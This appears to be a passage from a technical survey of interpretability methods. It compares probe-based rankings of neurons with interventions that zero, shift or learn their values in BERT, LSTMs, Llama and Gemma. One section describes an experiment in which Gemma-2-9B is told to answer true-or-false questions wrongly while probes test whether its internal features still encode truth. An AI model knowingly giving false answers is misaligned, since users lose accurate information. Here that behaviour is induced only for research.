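Antverg and Belinkov tested the same rankings of units first with probes and then with interventions. They ranked the units of multilingual BERT by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier, and by the difference in class means (Probeless). The data covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender, number and tense. They used layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

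Earlier studies scored each ranking with the same probe that produced it, so a high score could come from a good ranking or a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, which made seven rankings and 14 pairings.

In many combinations, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked units than the other did with its own top units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was the better one. This was common for parts of speech, where many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words that a classifier can memorise. The Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every combination once it had enough units, which suggests that it was memorising more.

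In other combinations, the linear classifier did better because the Gaussian classifier failed. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value, because few or none of the informative units followed a Gaussian distribution.

Both results are weak evidence about the rankings. With ten units, the Gaussian classifier was significantly more accurate than the linear one on six of the seven rankings, so using it would tend to make any ranking look good. Probeless usually came last of the three rankings in these tests.

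### Turning "makes" into "made"

Antverg and Belinkov intervened on each sentence by changing the top-ranked units for every word that had the attribute, then letting the later layers predict the words. They didn't mask the words in the input, so the model would normally reproduce them.

If intervening on the units changes the output word, the model was using something in them, but that information may be unrelated to the attribute. The "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV) score is therefore the share of all predictions that change to a word with the correct lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value of the attribute. For an intervention on tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts. A change to "make" doesn't count because it is still in the present tense, and neither does a change to "prepared", which is a different verb.

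They compared zeroing the units with shifting them. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, for instance from masculine to feminine, the shift moves each chosen unit $j$ in the direction of the new class:

$$h_j \;\leftarrow\; h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big).$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the unit's average activation over training words with value $z$. The multiplier $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked unit and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. They chose 8 as a compromise, using separate data, because larger multipliers changed more words as intended but also caused more unrelated errors.

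The two methods gave very different results for Spanish gender in layer 2. Zeroing the top 50 Probeless units produced a CLWV of 0% and changed only 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 units produced a CLWV of 37% and an error rate of 49%. The remaining 12% of words changed in some unintended way, so these units also affect things other than gender.

The table gives the highest useful CLWV for each ranking in layer 2, with the number of units at which shifting more stopped helping:

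| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50 units) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

In 24 such comparisons across three languages and three layers, Probeless scored highest in 19 and the linear ranking in five. The Gaussian ranking, which often did best with probes, never scored highest. The result was less clear in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless scored highest in 11 comparisons, the linear ranking in eight, and the two tied in five.

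Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to pick units the model uses. But their intervention favours Probeless, because it moves each unit in proportion to the difference in class means, which Probeless also ranks by, and gives the largest multipliers to the highest-ranked units. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking would move the activations as far with the same number of units. The linear ranking may benefit too, because it usually shares more units with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking does. Scaling every shift to the same total length would make the comparison between rankings fairer. The comparison between zeroing and shifting doesn't have this problem, since both used the same 50 units.

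### How zeroing misleads in both directions

Zeroing can miss units that the model uses. Suppose units A and B are both $+1$ after a plural subject and $-1$ after a singular one. A later layer adds them up and outputs "are" if the sum is positive and "is" if it is negative. For a sentence with a plural subject:

| Change | A | B | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | are |
| Zero A | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |
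| Zero B | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Give A its singular value | −1 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| Shift A twice as far | −3 | 1 | −2 | is |

The model uses both units, but zeroing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other still carries the information. Mean ablation would fail in the same way if half of the subjects are plural, since A's mean is then zero. Even setting A to its normal singular value only produces a tie. This may be why Antverg and Belinkov needed such a large multiplier. When they change 50 units, the other 718 still encode the original gender, so the 50 have to outweigh them, which pushes the top-ranked units far outside their normal range.

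Zeroing can also make an uninformative unit look important. Suppose the model also has a unit C that always equals 10, and the later layer outputs "are" if A + B + C is greater than 10. Zeroing C makes every verb singular, although C carries no information about the subject. Mean ablation correctly shows no effect, because C always equals its mean.

BERT showed signs of both problems. Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the other two layers, before the error rate changed. When errors appeared, most were common words such as "and" or "if". With 600 to 700 units zeroed, the model mostly produced nonsensical punctuation. In some combinations, zeroing the lowest-ranked units first gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

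### Searching for the intervention itself

A search can look directly for units whose change has the desired effect, instead of ranking units by what they predict and then testing them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks single coordinates of attention heads both ways. One ranking is based on how much the correct answer's log-probability falls when the model runs with that coordinate set to zero. The other is based on how much the coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label. The two rankings can disagree because only the first involves changing anything in the model.

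Testing units one at a time would miss A and B, so the search needs to consider combinations. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learn which units to change and what values to give them at the same time. If $h$ is the original activation vector, the altered one is

$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m\odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each unit to overwrite and a 0 for each unit to leave alone, and $b$ contains the new values. Suppose the model prefers the verb form $d$ and the researcher wants the other form, $t$. Training then minimises the ratio $p(d)/p(t)$, and the intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1.

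An L0 penalty limits the number of ones in the mask, and therefore how many units change. Unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't depend on how large any number is. Ordinary gradient training can't optimize this count because each entry has to jump from 0 to 1. During training, De Cao and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a random number between 0 and 1 that has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0, which gradient training can adjust smoothly. After training, they round each entry to 0 or 1.

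They tested the method on an LSTM, an older recurrent type of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. One task was to change a verb's number, and the other was to change "he" to "she", or the reverse, in sentences about people's professions.

| Task | Where the units change | Units, on average | Successful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | at the subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| Verb number | at every word | 3.3 | 99.3% |
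| Pronoun | at the subject only | 5.7 | 95.8% |
| Pronoun | at every word | 3.3 | 100% |

A further training term penalised changes to the model's other predictions. For verb number, when units were changed at every word, the term cut the average disturbance to those predictions by almost two-thirds, while the success rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. When units were changed only at the subject, the disturbance was small even without the term. De Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that specialised units handle verb number.

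The search was fairly consistent. Ten runs for verb number, with changes at the subject, all found the same four units and differed mainly in the fifth. However, many of the learned values were close to $+1$ or $-1$, the limits of an LSTM unit's output, so the results show what these units can do at extreme values, which may be more than they do in ordinary text.

### About 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement

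Arora and colleagues found the small circuits mentioned earlier through a similar search over roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the subject. Each phrase was paired with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural ("The secretary near the cars").

Gradients give an estimate of every neuron's effect at once, so there was no need to train a mask. A neuron's estimated effect is the difference in its activation between the two phrases, multiplied by the gradient, which is how fast the margin between the verb forms changes with that activation. For example, a neuron whose activation differs by 2 and whose gradient is 0.5 has an estimated effect of 1. The $k$ neurons with the highest estimates form the circuit.

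Such estimates can be wrong because the model isn't linear. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that changing some of the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B with the highest expected effect on an English–French task lowered the correct answer's logit. Arora and colleagues therefore used the estimates only to choose neurons and measured the results by running the original model.

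They used two tests. Let $m$ be the average margin of the whole model, $m_\varnothing$ the margin when every MLP neuron is at its mean, $m_C$ the margin when only the circuit's neurons keep their normal activations, and $m_{\bar C}$ the margin when only the circuit's neurons are at their means. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\bar C} - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

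A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. If the four margins were 3, 0.5, 2.75 and 0.75, faithfulness would be 0.9 and completeness 0.1.

Using both tests helps detect redundancy. If two separate groups of neurons could each perform the whole task, each group would have a faithfulness near 1, but also a completeness near 1, because the other group could replace it. A completeness near 0 means that the remaining neurons can't replace the circuit. None of the studies of hallucination neurons established this.

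About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and using the 200 or so mentioned earlier gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two in these totals. The tests replace only MLP neurons, so the attention blocks can still carry information from the subject to the verb.

The neurons' positions fit the task. In phrases like the one about secretaries, the important neurons at the subject and the following preposition were generally in the middle layers and tracked the noun's number. Those at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and tracked the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

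### Neurons compared with sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often trace circuits through SAE features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues compared the two on the same verb task, using SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

The result depended on the method used to estimate effects. The first method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over ten steps between the two phrases. With this method, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features to do equally well. The second method, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants for the given phrase and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, neuron circuits were about as small as those from SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

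If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and its circuits could include the remaining error as an extra component. Neurons have no such error because they are part of the model. Neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, increasing the SAE from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference.

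Choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow task, and analyzing neurons may work less well on other tasks. Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, picked out 23 by hand, partly on the basis of automatic descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six. This is weaker evidence than the verb results because they chose each group's strength using the same question they tested it on.

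A follow-up with one neuron from the "say a capital" group is more convincing. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 in 50 questions about different cities. In most questions, this could change the top answer from the correct capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. One would expect this if the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital, because the state is the intermediate step in the reasoning.

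### Units chosen for their effect

It may seem circular to choose units for their large effect and then report that they have a large effect. The effect may be luck, as with the best of 10,000 noise units. Even if the effect is real, the model may not normally use those units for the property, because a model has so many neurons that some small set can probably push almost any output in almost any direction.

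Testing the units on new prompts makes it unlikely that their effect was a chance result on the prompts used to choose them. Arora and colleagues chose neurons on 300 pairs of phrases for each type of sentence and tested them on 40 others. For verb number, De Cao and colleagues used 11,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. But in both cases the test sentences followed the same templates as the training sentences, and De Cao and colleagues built theirs from only 20 nouns and 15 verbs, so the tests don't show that the units matter in ordinary text.

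The second part of the worry applies less to circuits than to shifts or learned values. In the faithfulness test, the chosen neurons keep the activations that the phrase produces instead of being set to new values, while all other neurons stay at their averages. A high score shows that the chosen neurons' normal activity is enough to choose the right verb, given working attention blocks.

A method that changes the chosen units needs a comparison with changing other units. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide unusually thorough comparisons in *Decodability is Not Causality*, though only for SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and started with a probe that still separated true statements from false ones. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by the gradient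 of the margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features (11%) were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance alone would produce just two or three.

They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
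| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Two rows are relevant to the concern about circularity. The features with the highest gradients were chosen for their expected effect on the answer, but removing them changed few answers, so choosing features this way doesn't guarantee that they have an effect. The features in the first row had the largest effect, although they were chosen without using the model's answers. They were chosen because they matched the probe's direction and were also strongly active. This is good evidence that the model uses part of the information the probe detects. It also shows that the direction of a probe's weights is a poor way to identify that part.

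The size of the change doesn't explain the differences either. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers. The same number of features high only on the probe's list changed 8.5%, and random features changed 1.0%. The order was the same, but the gap between the first two was smaller.

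Last, the effect must be limited to the property. CLWV checks this for grammar by requiring the rest of the word to stay the same, and De Cao and colleagues' extra training term serves a similar purpose. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still always answered "True" or "False", and it did, but this is a weak check. Their breakdown of the changed answers is more informative. Across 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model clearly uses these features, but in this test they acted more like a bias towards answering "True" than a record of which statements are true.
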